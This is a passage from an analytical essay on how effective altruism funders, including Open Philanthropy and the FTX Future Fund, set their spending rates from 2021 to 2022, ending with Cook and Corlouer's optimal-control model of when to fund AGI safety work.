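The model also included a parameter, η, for how quickly returns diminish. Open Philanthropy assumed that η was 0.375 for GiveWell's opportunities, so doubling the funding lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%. For research and advocacy, it expected returns closer to logarithmic (η = 1), where doubling the funding halves the value of the next dollar.

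The standard formula gives a rough idea of what a 9% spending rate requires. In this case δ is the yearly rate at which opportunities get worse. With a 5% return, the formula gives these spending rates:

| Discount rate δ | Spending rate, η = 0.375 | Spending rate, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6.5% | 9% | 6% |
| 8% | 13% | 7% |

So a 9% rate is reasonable if opportunities get worse by about 6.5% a year. But when returns diminish this slowly, small changes in δ have large effects on the rate. Adding 2% a year for the chance that AGI makes later grants useless, which is about what Cotra's median of 2055 implies, would raise it from 9% to about 14%. The fifty-year limit raises it only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Equal annual payments over fifty years would each be only 5.5% of the initial capital, so the donors' wish to spend down can't explain the 9% without the assumption that opportunities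 are getting worse.

At these settings, spending under the formula also falls by about 4% a year. The best plan in Open Philanthropy's simulation was similarly to give a large amount at once and then fewer dollars each year, though Favaloro and Berger suspected that this might be a flaw in the model. They also expected the bar to fall by about 4% a year, mostly because of investment returns. If saved money grows, a later grant can do less good per dollar and still be worth as much as a grant today.

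### The allocations of 2021 and 2022

The new model was one of several influences on the funding bar in November 2021. Open Philanthropy had just doubled the value it placed on a year of healthy life, from $50,000 to $100,000. By itself, this would have raised the bar for GiveWell's mix of programmes from about 1,000x to 1,300x. Other changes lowered the bar by roughly 20%, so it stayed near 1,000x. The model implied that Open Philanthropy should spend faster, Open Philanthropy's assets had grown, and it expected GiveWell's charities to receive about twice as much money from all donors as it would have guessed in 2019.

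On the assumed curve, that expected doubling would lower the bar by 23%, slightly more than it actually fell. GiveWell had also found more good opportunities than expected, which raised the bar. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the change came from the timing model, especially as the expected money included Open Philanthropy's own. Favaloro and Berger weren't confident that the bar was within a factor of two of the right answer.

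In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced $300 million for 2021, up from $100 million the year before, and tentatively planned $500 million for each of the next two years. He gave four reasons: GiveWell's progress in finding opportunities, growth in the money available from Open Philanthropy and similar donors, the higher value placed on saving lives, and more thorough work on how these factors interact. GiveWell planned to hold about $110 million of the money until 2022 because it expected to find much better uses for it in the next few years. Some of Open Philanthropy's faster spending therefore only moved savings from one organisation to another.

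By July 2022, a fall in the stock market had reduced Open Philanthropy's available assets by about 40% since the end of 2021. Its estimate of the best spending rate, now 8% to 10%, had barely changed, but applying that rate to a smaller fund meant spending fewer dollars, so Open Philanthropy raised the bar to between 1,100x and 1,200x. A higher bar affects GiveWell's charities more than most because so many of their grants are close to it. On the assumed curve, raising the bar from 1,000x to 1,150x cuts their funding by 31%, compared with 13% for work with logarithmic returns.

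GiveWell's progress partly offset the lost assets. It was on track to find at least $600 million of opportunities at least eight times as good as cash transfers to the global poor, whereas Open Philanthropy had expected $430 million. With both changes included, the model was consistent with giving GiveWell's charities between $250 million and $450 million. Berger and Favaloro chose $350 million, the middle of that range. They committed to that amount in advance so that other donors would not fear that their gifts would reduce Open Philanthropy's.

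Greater precision would not have helped Open Philanthropy much. It estimated that giving $100 million too much or too little would lose about as much impact as wasting $5 million. If a funder has balanced its spending well, the next dollar does about as much good in every area and year, so a slightly misplaced dollar still does nearly as much good.

GiveWell lowered its forecast of that year's funding to between $500 million and $600 million, partly because of Open Philanthropy's cut. Berger felt some responsibility for the resulting gap, because announcing the tentative $500 million had led some donors to hold back gifts they might have made. In 2023 Open Philanthropy committed $300 million over three years, which brought its support back to $100 million a year, a fifth of what it had tentatively planned for 2023.

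Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 and 2022 that it hoped to publish the model. In February 2023 Tristan Cook, who by then had his own timing model, commented on the EA Forum copy of Berger and Favaloro's post to ask whether Open Philanthropy still planned to publish. The posts give only the main results and a few inputs, so outsiders can't check how the simulation reached 9%.

### Why a model shaped the health budget and not the AI budget

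Open Philanthropy said that modelling was among its reasons for giving more to GiveWell's charities, and it specified the spending rate and the effect on its funding bar. It also changed its budget when the inputs changed, as a funder that relies on a model should. But the model and the larger budget became public within days of each other, so it is hard to tell whether staff favoured an increase before they built the model.

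The model probably helped set the general pace of spending, while asset prices and the supply of good grants explain most of the changes from one year to the next. Rising assets and GiveWell's progress both favoured larger grants in 2021, so the increase from $100 million to $300 million is weak evidence that the model mattered. The 2022 figure is more informative. Assets had fallen by 40%, so keeping to the planned share would have meant giving $300 million rather than $500 million. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million, which was more than in 2021 and nearly double that year's share of assets. GiveWell's extra opportunities are a good reason for some of the increase, but Open Philanthropy had already planned a higher spending rate before the market fell.

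The evidence that the last-dollar project influenced spending is much weaker. It could have done so, because the idea and a first estimate existed before the longtermist budget grew in 2021 and 2022. But Cotra described the estimate as a check on whether longtermism could absorb more money, and it was too imprecise to distinguish good AI grants from bad ones. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy said that no such estimate had yet overridden its informal judgement, which is strong evidence against a larger role.

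Cotra's interview suggests why the two sides differed. She said that the near-term side used quantitative estimates "way, way more" than the longtermist side. Near-term staff could compare hundreds of possible causes by how many lives each improved per dollar. GiveWell's charities were even easier to model, because Open Philanthropy could convert their results, lives saved and income gained, into one unit. A charity that distributes bednets in one region can usually do so in the next at a similar cost, so past grants are a fair guide to what another $10 million will do. Even these estimates were accurate only to within about a factor of two.

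For AI, a model would have had to estimate how each grant changed the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Past grants were little help as evidence, since the field was small and changing, and a grant to train someone in machine learning might not show results for years. Ranking all future grants also made little sense, because earlier grants determined which opportunities would exist. Researchers funded in 2021, for example, might start the organisations that needed money in 2025. Open Philanthropy later ranked its past longtermist grants instead, when it had to raise its bar for funding after the collapse of FTX.

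Staff and talent also limited spending. Open Philanthropy could give hundreds of millions of dollars to GiveWell, which had its own researchers and could hold money until it found a use for it, but longtermist grantmakers had no similar organisation to fund. Berger and Favaloro noted that even in malaria research, funding a dozen more scientists may achieve little if there aren't enough suitable people to hire. AI safety had far fewer people to draw on. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its health model didn't distinguish between quadrupling a programme in one year and doing so over a decade. That simplification is tolerable for bednets, but how fast the field could grow was a large part of deciding when to spend on AI safety.

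A good timing model would probably have been worth more for AI than for global health. If returns to AI safety spending are roughly logarithmic, spending 20% too much or too little wastes nearly three times as large a share of the budget as the same error does with GiveWell's charities, where returns diminish more slowly.

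## 2021 to October 2022: funders spend and hire faster

By mid-2021, the wealth of effective altruism's main donors was growing much faster than their giving. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes. By his estimate, that total had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and donors were giving away just over 1% of it each year. Todd moved slightly towards giving now because of these figures. Within a year, the movement's two largest funders were both planning to give much more.

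### The $46 billion

Todd took a rough estimate of each donor's wealth and counted the part he thought they had committed. For Good Ventures, he used Forbes' estimate that Moskovitz was worth $25 billion and assumed 90% of that was committed. Forbes had put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $9 billion in April 2021. In July, a private funding round valued FTX at $18 billion, which raised his fortune to about $16.2 billion.

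| Donors | Committed ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 |
| FTX team | 16.5 |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 |
| Founders Pledge members | 0.8 |
| Giving What We Can members, who pledge part of their income | 0.5 |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 |
| Total | 46.1 |

The first two rows make up 85% of the total, and much of that wealth was on paper. FTX's founders held most of its equity, so they could not have sold a large part of it without crashing the price. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it. He thought the total could be off by $10 billion, and in a later talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said his figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Even Moskovitz's wealth was hard to estimate. In a November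 2022 exchange that Sempere (2022) reproduced, Moskovitz said that Forbes' estimate was about half of Bloomberg's, and that Bloomberg's was close but left out about $3 billion of foundation assets.

The growth rate and the spending rate are both rough too. Todd guessed that donors had committed about $10 billion in 2015 and spread the increase over five years. Spreading it over the six years or so to July 2021 gives about 29% a year instead of 37%. His figure for yearly giving, $420 million, dated from early 2020 and relied on Open Philanthropy's average grants from 2017 to 2019. He divided it by 2021 wealth to get a spending rate of 0.9%. The rate is 1.4% without FTX, whose founders had so far given only millions a year.

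Todd compared this rate with a survey from a 2020 meeting of leaders in effective altruism. The median participant thought the movement should give away 3% of its capital a year, which would have been about $1.4 billion in 2021. In early 2020 Todd had thought longtermist donors were already giving about 3%, so he could not tell whether they should speed up. He changed his mind mainly because their wealth had grown. He called the argument fairly weak by itself, because the quality of the available grants and funders' ability to choose well also mattered.

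Todd was more worried about a shortage of people, which he illustrated with figures he called semi-made-up. In his example, donors had $10 billion in 2015 and employed 30% of the movement's 2,500 members at $100,000 each. Salaries would cost $75 million a year, while the capital could produce $200 million a year indefinitely. With $50 billion and 7,500 members in 2021, salaries would cost $225 million and the capital would produce $1 billion. The surplus, which Todd called a "funding overhang", grew from $125 million to $775 million a year. Donors could still invest that money or hire people from outside the movement, but he expected them to miss some especially good opportunities. If he was right, funders could not spend much faster until they had more people who could run large projects and judge grants.

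### MacAskill's case for speed

William MacAskill, a philosopher and another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, addressed the question in May 2022 in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022). By then Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion. MacAskill described himself as unusually sympathetic to patient philanthropy, and he did not think a decisive moment for humanity was much more likely in the next decade than fifty years later. But he still thought giving should increase greatly.

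One of MacAskill's reasons was diminishing returns, which lead even a patient donor to spend some money every year. Another was that money spent building the movement had been a good investment. He estimated that about $200 million of spending had produced more than $30 billion of potential funding. Most of that $30 billion was Bankman-Fried's unsold stake in a volatile business, though MacAskill thought the return looked very good even without FTX. He also argued that funders should build the capacity to spend large sums before they were sure they wanted to. They could leave it unused, but they would lose time if they waited to build it until they needed it. He admitted that it also felt wrong to hold so much money while people were suffering, a reason unrelated to impact.

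The movement would have had to give away about $2 billion a year just to spend the returns on its wealth. MacAskill guessed that the FTX Future Fund might give $300 million in 2022, about 30% of the movement's total giving. A 5% return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang would have been $1.5 billion, so their wealth would have kept growing even if the fund had tripled its grants.

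MacAskill used the Gates Foundation to show how a large funder can fall behind its own plans. The foundation gave away about $6 billion a year, while the assets behind it had grown from $100 billion to $316 billion since 2000. He calculated that spending those assets within fifty years would take more than $17 billion a year. The spend-down formula gives the same answer (5.5% of $316 billion is about $17.3 billion), but both calculations take the fifty-year deadline as given.

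He also listed reasons against rapid growth. Funders might do it badly and harm the movement's culture in ways that are hard to reverse. Returns might diminish extremely fast. Enormous sums might also be very valuable later, for example to pay for computing power in the run-up to AGI.

### The FTX Future Fund

MacAskill was also one of the four people who ran the Future Fund, although he wrote his essay in a personal capacity. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead and colleagues launched the fund on 28 February 2022 with *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). They planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year, depending on how many outstanding opportunities they found. That would be between 0.4% and 4.2% of Bankman-Fried's $24 billion.

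The team's main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving away money on a large scale. It wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Because it had no staff who specialised in particular causes, it started with methods that relied on other people's ideas and judgement.

One of these was regranting, in which a funder gives other people budgets to make grants on its behalf. The Future Fund started with 21 regrantors, most with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend within about six months. By April it had more than 100 regrantors, some with smaller budgets, and more than 60 people who could recommend grants but had no budget. Staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved or rejected it within 72 hours. Regrantors' pay depended partly on the number and quality of their grants.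 The fund set aside more than $100 million for this trial, which was to run until the end of September.

The other method was an open call. For three weeks, anyone could apply for any amount, and the fund received more than 1,700 applications. By June the results were as follows:

| Method | Grants and investments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million |
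| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million |

The fund had passed its minimum for the year in under four months. It expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would bring the total to about $157 million. The new methods had produced many grants, but more than half the money had gone to projects that staff chose themselves, much as they might have done at Open Philanthropy. AI received $20 million, or 15% of the money granted so far, less than either biological risks or effective altruism itself.

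The funder also soon ran short of grantmaking capacity (the number of grants its staff could find, judge and oversee), despite its new fortune and deliberately light process. The open call went somewhat worse than the team had expected, and the team thought its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour of work. It had no plans for another call in the next few months.

### A prize for changing the fund's mind

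In September 2022 the fund offered to pay people who could change its views on AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) listed Beckstead's own probabilities. He gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by January 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, he gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of its future potential.

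The fund offered $500,000 for an argument that moved the first of these probabilities down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered the same sums for changing its estimate of the risk from losing control, with thresholds of 7% and 35% for the smaller prize and 3% and 75% for the larger. The fund would also pay $500,000 for lowering the 60% estimate to 30%. A panel of forecasters with strong records would check whether the fund had unfairly passed over any entries, and could recommend further prizes.

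Beckstead and his colleagues gave a financial reason for such large prizes. They thought it quite possible that concern about AI was a "misguided sideshow", that they should focus on AI even more, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning that any of these was true would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They did not say how much they would spend at each probability, and all three possibilities concerned what to fund rather than when to fund it.

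A timing model could have filled that gap. The table below converts each probability for January 2043 into a constant yearly chance of AGI and uses that as the discount rate, δ. It then applies the standard formula with a 5% return and η = 1.5, as before.

| Chance of AGI by 2043 | Prize for the change | Yearly chance | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.5 million | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| 10% | $500,000 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
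| 20% (the fund's view) | – | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 45% | $500,000 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 75% | $1.5 million | 6.6% | 6.1% |

For a fortune of $24 billion, moving from 20% to 45% would add about $290 million a year to the budget, while moving down to 10% would cut only about $100 million. An argument for shorter timelines would therefore have changed the pace of spending much more than one for longer timelines, even though the fund offered the same prize for both.

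Readers doubted that the contest would work. One thought that three months was too short for anyone who didn't already have a draft or a worked-out argument. Others said they didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs his conclusions depended on. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of its AI reports. Some reviewers disagreed strongly, including two economists who thought explosive economic growth very unlikely, but the fund still relied on the reports. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of them, replied that he had published a response to every review and that the reviews were more favourable than nostalgebraist suggested.

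The fund never judged the entries, because FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes.

### Open Philanthropy's expansion

Open Philanthropy held its giving at $200 million to $300 million a year for several years after 2017, while it assessed its progress and built up its staff. In 2021 it recommended over $400 million of grants. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, set a goal of roughly doubling that in 2022 and tripling it by 2025. Open Philanthropy also planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and over 100 within four years. It hoped to have about 80 staff by the end of 2022, having taken nearly seven years to reach its existing size.

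In 2022, Open Philanthropy hired more quickly than planned but gave less than planned. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported 38 new staff, which nearly doubled the team, and over $650 million in recommended grants, about 60% more than in 2021. Berger attributed the mid-year change of plan to the fall in the stock market.

Open Philanthropy also began to invite applications, having previously found most of its grants through its own research and contacts. Its longtermist programmes offered money to students, organisers of university groups, academics who wanted to develop courses, and researchers trying to make deep-learning systems follow human intentions. It funded hundreds of individuals and small projects this way. The largest open programme, the $150 million Regranting Challenge, supported global health and wellbeing, so the overall total is a poor guide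 to how fast longtermist grants grew.

According to Berger, the number and size of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending, and by 2022 the field was able to use more money. This must be partly because earlier grants had paid to train people and start organisations.

### Did fast money lower standards?

In March and April 2022, people within effective altruism began to publish worries about the new money. Some thought free spending looked bad and would distort people's thinking. One critic had heard of online groups that discussed how to game grant applications, and thought the Atlas Fellowship's unconditional $50,000 scholarships would tempt applicants to cheat.

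MacAskill shared several of these concerns. He wrote that living cheaply and giving money away shows that someone cares about the cause, while an outsider can't tell whether someone flying business class is saving time or enjoying the perks. He also worried that people might come to believe whatever helped them get funding, and that weak projects might survive for years because no customers would force them to close.

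He replied that the bar was still high. The Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applications to its open call, and many projects that received initial funding would not get more. Regranting gave people with unpopular ideas several places to ask for money. He expected funders to lose more by being too timid than by wasting money, because critics notice a failed project but nobody notices one that never started.

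He gave an example in which a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but the last reveals a way to spend $100 million that does 20% more good than the funder's last dollar. The funder spends $10 million and gains the equivalent of $20 million. The example is sound, but it only works if the funder can tell which grant succeeded. In June 2022 the Future Fund was still developing a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants. One reader suggested also assessing rejected applications a few years later, so that the fund could see what difference its money had made. A 95% rejection rate is weak evidence of high standards when a funder has invited almost anyone to apply.

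Another reader of MacAskill's essay thought he had missed the biggest danger, which was that so much money would attract people willing to deceive the movement, and members would no longer be able to tell who shared their aims. The reader predicted that within five years some people might work full time on persuading particular grantmakers to give them money. The reader also pointed out that the money still belonged to a few donors, who could withdraw it if they disliked how others used it. MacAskill had suggested drawing on more funders, encouraging independent thinking and praising people who close failed projects, but these measures would do little to stop a skilled deceiver.

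### Why funders sped up

By 2022, Trammell and Dickens had published timing models that funders could have used. The Future Fund did not mention one when it launched or when it announced the AI prize. Todd relied on a survey. Karnofsky and Berger did not cite a timing model for their plan to double and then triple Open Philanthropy's grants, although the simulation described earlier did inform Open Philanthropy's giving to GiveWell's charities.

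MacAskill cited a simple model of Trammell's in a footnote. Under the model, the best rate of spending was 2.4% of capital a year if the present is a moderately influential time, and 0.83% if donors' influence will stay level for fifty years and then fall permanently to a tenth of that level. MacAskill told readers not to rely on either number. His figures imply that the movement would give about $1 billion of its roughly $40 billion in 2022, or 2.5%. The model therefore supported an increase from Todd's 1% to the 2022 level, but MacAskill wanted to go beyond that level, and the model gave no reason to do so. He published the footnote more than two months after the Future Fund had announced its plans, and it seems to illustrate a view he held for other reasons.

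He counted the chance of transformative AI within twenty years among the reasons to give more. Beckstead was also impressed by progress in deep learning and could not rule out AGI within five to ten years. But he put the chance by 2043 at 20%, only about twice the minimum that Karnofsky had given in 2016 for a similar period. In the formula, that change raises the spending rate from 2.0% to 2.4%, far too little to explain what funders did.

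Bankman-Fried's views on risk don't explain it either. He argued publicly that a donor should be close to neutral about financial risk, because even billions of dollars are small compared with the world's problems, so the last billion does nearly as much good as the first. In the formula, that puts η close to zero. This is a good reason to make risky investments and to fund projects that will probably fail. But a donor with η close to zero should spend everything at once only if δ is higher than the return on investments, and otherwise keep saving. With Beckstead's δ of 1.1% and a 5% return, the donor would save.

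New wealth is enough to explain the growth in FTX's spending. The company did not exist in 2015, and by 2022 its founders had a fortune they had promised to give away and almost no existing grants. Any plausible spending rate would have produced a large new programme.

Open Philanthropy's giving is harder to explain, because it gave about 60% more in a year when its assets lost almost half their value. Its spending rate rose sharply even as the market fell. The most likely reasons are that it had made its plans before the fall, had hired the staff to carry them out, and still had donors who intended to give away nearly everything within their lifetimes.

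## October 2022: a model that recommended spending more

While funders were speeding up their spending, the timing models available to them left out most of the steps by which money might make AI safer. On 24 October 2022, Tristan Cook, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Guillaume Corlouer published a more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their AI risk capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Cook and Corlouer estimated the actual rate at no more than 3%. They also released the model as a program, so that funders could enter their own beliefs about when AGI will arrive and how hard it will be to make it safe.

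### Money, research and influence

In the model, a single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. The funder spends some of it on research, some on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, trained safety researchers and safe AI models that the funder's side controls. Influence is the degree of control over how other people develop AGI, through personal contacts or through legislation. Three equations describe how money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time. A prime marks a yearly rate of change, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence:

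M′ = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) + λ_R × R

I′ = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × c(t) + λ_I × I

Money grows at rate r and shrinks with spending. The exponents η_R and η_I produce diminishing returns. With η_R = 0.3, doubling the research budget makes research accumulate only 23% faster. These exponents run in the opposite direction to the η in the standard spending-rate formula, where a higher value means returns diminish faster, so an exponent of 0.3 here corresponds to η = 0.7 there.

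The α terms determine whether a larger stock makes further progress cheaper (if α is above zero) or more expensive (if it is below zero). The λ terms are negative because research becomes outdated and contacts at one AI company matter less if another takes the lead. c(t) is the amount of influence a dollar buys, which falls as more people compete to influence AI developers.

| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
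|---|---|---|
| Capital for AI risk | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of capital in 2022 | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Eventual growth of capital | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Returns to research spending, η_R | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns to influence spending, η_I | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research, α_R | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence, α_I | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
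| Loss of research over time, λ_R | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| Loss of influence over time, λ_I | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 |
| Discount rate, d | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |

Cook chose these values, and Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. Cook spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". His best guesses were that half of any influence disappears in 2.8 years and half of any research in about 23 years. He also guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

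The value he chose for research may be optimistic. He guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. Those guesses imply yearly losses of about 12% and 3%, and he chose the low end of that range. However, not all safety research is about language models.

### From preparedness to success

The model combines research and influence into one number, preparedness (S):

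S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how well one stock can replace the other. If ρ = 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. If ρ is far below zero, the scarcer stock limits what the two can achieve together. Cook chose ρ = 0.3 because he thought that the problem was mainly technical but that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

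If AGI arrives at time t, the probability that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

When a funder is badly unprepared, an extra unit of preparedness adds little to the chance of success. Each unit adds more as preparedness approaches S₀, where the chance of success is 50%, and less beyond it. The parameter l is the steepness of the curve relating preparedness to the chance of success.

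The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises U, which adds up the chance of success over every date when AGI might arrive:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

The model represents the funder's AI timelines as p(t), the probability of AGI arriving at each date. The discount rate d covers only other events that could make the work useless, such as a nuclear war or somebody else solving the problem first. A grant made in 2022 produces its benefit when AGI arrives, unlike in the standard formula.

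Cook and Corlouer also included an optional "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend a fraction f of its remaining money M. If the period lasts T years, the funder spends at a constant rate of f × M/T a year. For example, a funder that can spend 10% of its $4 billion within six months would spend at a rate of $800 million a year. Cook guessed that the period would last six months, based on how far a less cautious company might be behind a leading one that was holding back its AGI for safety reasons. The main results set f to zero, so the funder gets no such warning.

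### How the model finds a schedule

A schedule sets spending on research and influence at every moment until 2100, so no computer could try every possible schedule. Cook and Corlouer used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for steering systems that change over time. It assigns each stock a shadow price at each date, which is how much one more unit of that stock at that date would add to U.

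On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research or influence adds as much to U as a dollar left in the fund. If it added more, the funder could gain by spending faster. The shadow price of money falls at the rate r because a dollar received earlier can be invested for longer. The chance that AGI arrives soon lowers the shadow price of research over time, since research completed after AGI arrives can no longer help.

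With α_R = 0, these conditions imply that research spending grows at this yearly rate:

g = (r − q) / 0.7

where q is the yearly rate at which the shadow price of research falls. This has the same form as the standard rule, g = (r − δ)/η. But δ was a fixed number, whereas q depends on how likely AGI is that year and how much research already exists. The best schedule can therefore rise for some years and then fall.

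The program starts with set amounts of money, research and influence. In 2100, no money should remain, and research and influence have no further value in the model. The program searches for a schedule that meets these starting and ending conditions, but it may find one that is better than similar schedules and not the best overall. The printed equations contain some slips, including sign errors, though the code may not contain them.

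### Results by timeline and difficulty

Cook and Corlouer calculated spending schedules for nine cases, which combined three AGI timelines with three levels of difficulty. The shortest timeline gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. The other two had medians of 2040 and 2050. They defined each level of difficulty by the chance of success if AGI arrived in 2022 and the steepness of the curve. The last column below follows from those two numbers.

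| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | Steepness l | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units |

The best schedules had these approximate average spending rates for 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
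| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

The last row gives ranges because the post's figures are inconsistent. It puts the average for the hard case with a 2050 median at about 5% in one passage, 6.5% in another and 9% in a third, without indicating which is right. All three are above 3%, but if 9% is correct, the lowest recommended rate would be nearly twice the headline minimum.

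Spending is split about evenly between research and influence in all nine cases. Shorter timelines raise spending most when safety is hard. When the problem is easy, the funder is already near the steep middle of the success curve, where the next unit of preparedness is worth the most. That unit is worth three quarters of its maximum value, compared with less than a sixth when the problem is hard. A funder facing a hard problem can save until it can afford to reach the steep part if AGI is probably decades away, but it doesn't have time to do that if AGI will probably arrive by 2030.

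Cook and Corlouer compared each schedule with a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. The best schedule raised U by at least these percentages:

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These gains are lower bounds, partly because the program may have missed better schedules. The post's discussion gives a gain of about 30% for medium difficulty and medium timelines, twice the 14.9% in the table. The table is the better guide, and it shows that timing matters much less if AGI is distant. A funder who expected AGI around 2050 and thought safety was hard would lose very little by continuing to spend 4%.

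### The gap between the advice and actual spending

To estimate actual spending rates, Cook and Corlouer had to guess how much of each funder's wealth was meant for AI. Open Philanthropy had about $17.8 billion and had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. If at least a sixth of its wealth was meant for AI, it was spending at most about 2.7% of that portion a year. For FTX, they assumed that at least a tenth of a $16.6 billion fortune was meant for AI, so the Future Fund's $31 million of AI grants came to at most 1.9% of that portion.

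The estimated spending rates depend heavily on the assumed shares. If Open Philanthropy intended only a tenth of its money for AI, its rate was 4.5%, close to the bottom of the recommended range. But the two funders' combined grants were 2.8% of the model's $4 billion, so the overall estimate of no more than 3% is reasonable.

An average of 12% a year of $4 billion would be $480 million, more than four times what the two funders were spending. Under the model's assumptions, quadrupling the research budget makes research accumulate only about 50% faster, and quadrupling the influence budget makes influence accumulate about 30% faster. The advice therefore allows for grants becoming less effective as the budget grows, but it depends on the funder being able to make that many grants.

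Much of the gap also comes from the assumption that capital grows by 20% a year at first. A funder who spent 12% a year would probably have more money in 2030 than in 2022, because growth would average more than 12% over those years. Cook and Corlouer's "default" strategy is to spend exactly as much as capital grows, so it would start at 20% a year. The best schedules beat it by only 5% to 15%, which suggests that the main mistake a funder can make in the model is to let fast-growing capital accumulate.

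The 20% figure is hard to defend as an investment return. It comes from an estimate that effective altruism had $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion in mid-2022, which is growth of about 18% a year over seven years. But $17 billion of the 2022 total was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which did not exist in 2015. Excluding his fortune, growth was about 6% a year.

### What changes the answer

Cook and Corlouer varied one input at a time. The best spending rate was lower than in their main case, but still above the actual rate, when capital grew at 5% a year or when its annual growth started at 10% and fell to 5%. In both cases, the funder should also spend faster than its capital grows.

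The standard formula would predict the opposite effect of growth. Under that formula, if returns diminish as slowly as they do for research here, a donor with better investments should save more. The S-shaped curve probably explains at least part of the difference. A funder that expects to be rich can expect to reach the steep part of the curve, so it has more reason to start buying preparedness now.

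A higher discount rate also favours early spending. Cook and Corlouer tested rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5%. One reader thought 2% was much too high, because the model accounts for AGI separately. At 2%, success in 2100 is worth 21% as much as success in 2022. If the rate reflects only the risk of other disasters, it implies a 79% chance that one of them will make the work useless by 2100.

If returns diminish more slowly, the best spending rate rises, because a large yearly budget wastes less. The best rate also depends on whether research is serial, meaning that each discovery has to wait for the one before, so a bigger field gets stuck on a few problems that only a few people can solve. The authors represented this with α_R = −0.5 and used +0.5 for research that becomes easier to divide among many people as the field grows. Both values led to faster spending than α_R = 0. With +0.5, this is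 because early research makes later research cheaper. The authors had no explanation for the result with −0.5 and planned to study it further.

Adding a fire alarm raised U by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money over six months, and by 56% if it could spend 20% over a year. It also raised recommended spending before the alarm, although one might expect a warning to favour saving. The authors concluded that funders should try to recognise when AGI is close and should plan how to spend at that point.

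If research and influence are very poor substitutes, the funder should spend heavily on influence, because in the model it already has relatively more research. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research.

Some combinations of inputs reverse the usual advice. In one example, the median date for AGI is 2030, the chance of success if AGI arrives immediately is 0.1%, and the discount rate is 0.5%. The funder does best to save for the less likely case in which AGI comes late, because the funder's money can make much difference only in that case. In another example, the median is 2050, but the funder should spend heavily at once because influence quickly becomes expensive and research can't replace it. Cotton-Barratt had also argued for focusing on early AGI, though not because influence would cost more later.

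### A second model and a simulation

Cook and Corlouer built an alternative model, in which the funder's stock includes people, skills and trust as well as money. The funder can use up this stock on direct work, such as making a current AI system safer or asking a policymaker for a favour, but the benefits fade quickly. They presented this model as further support for a higher spending rate.

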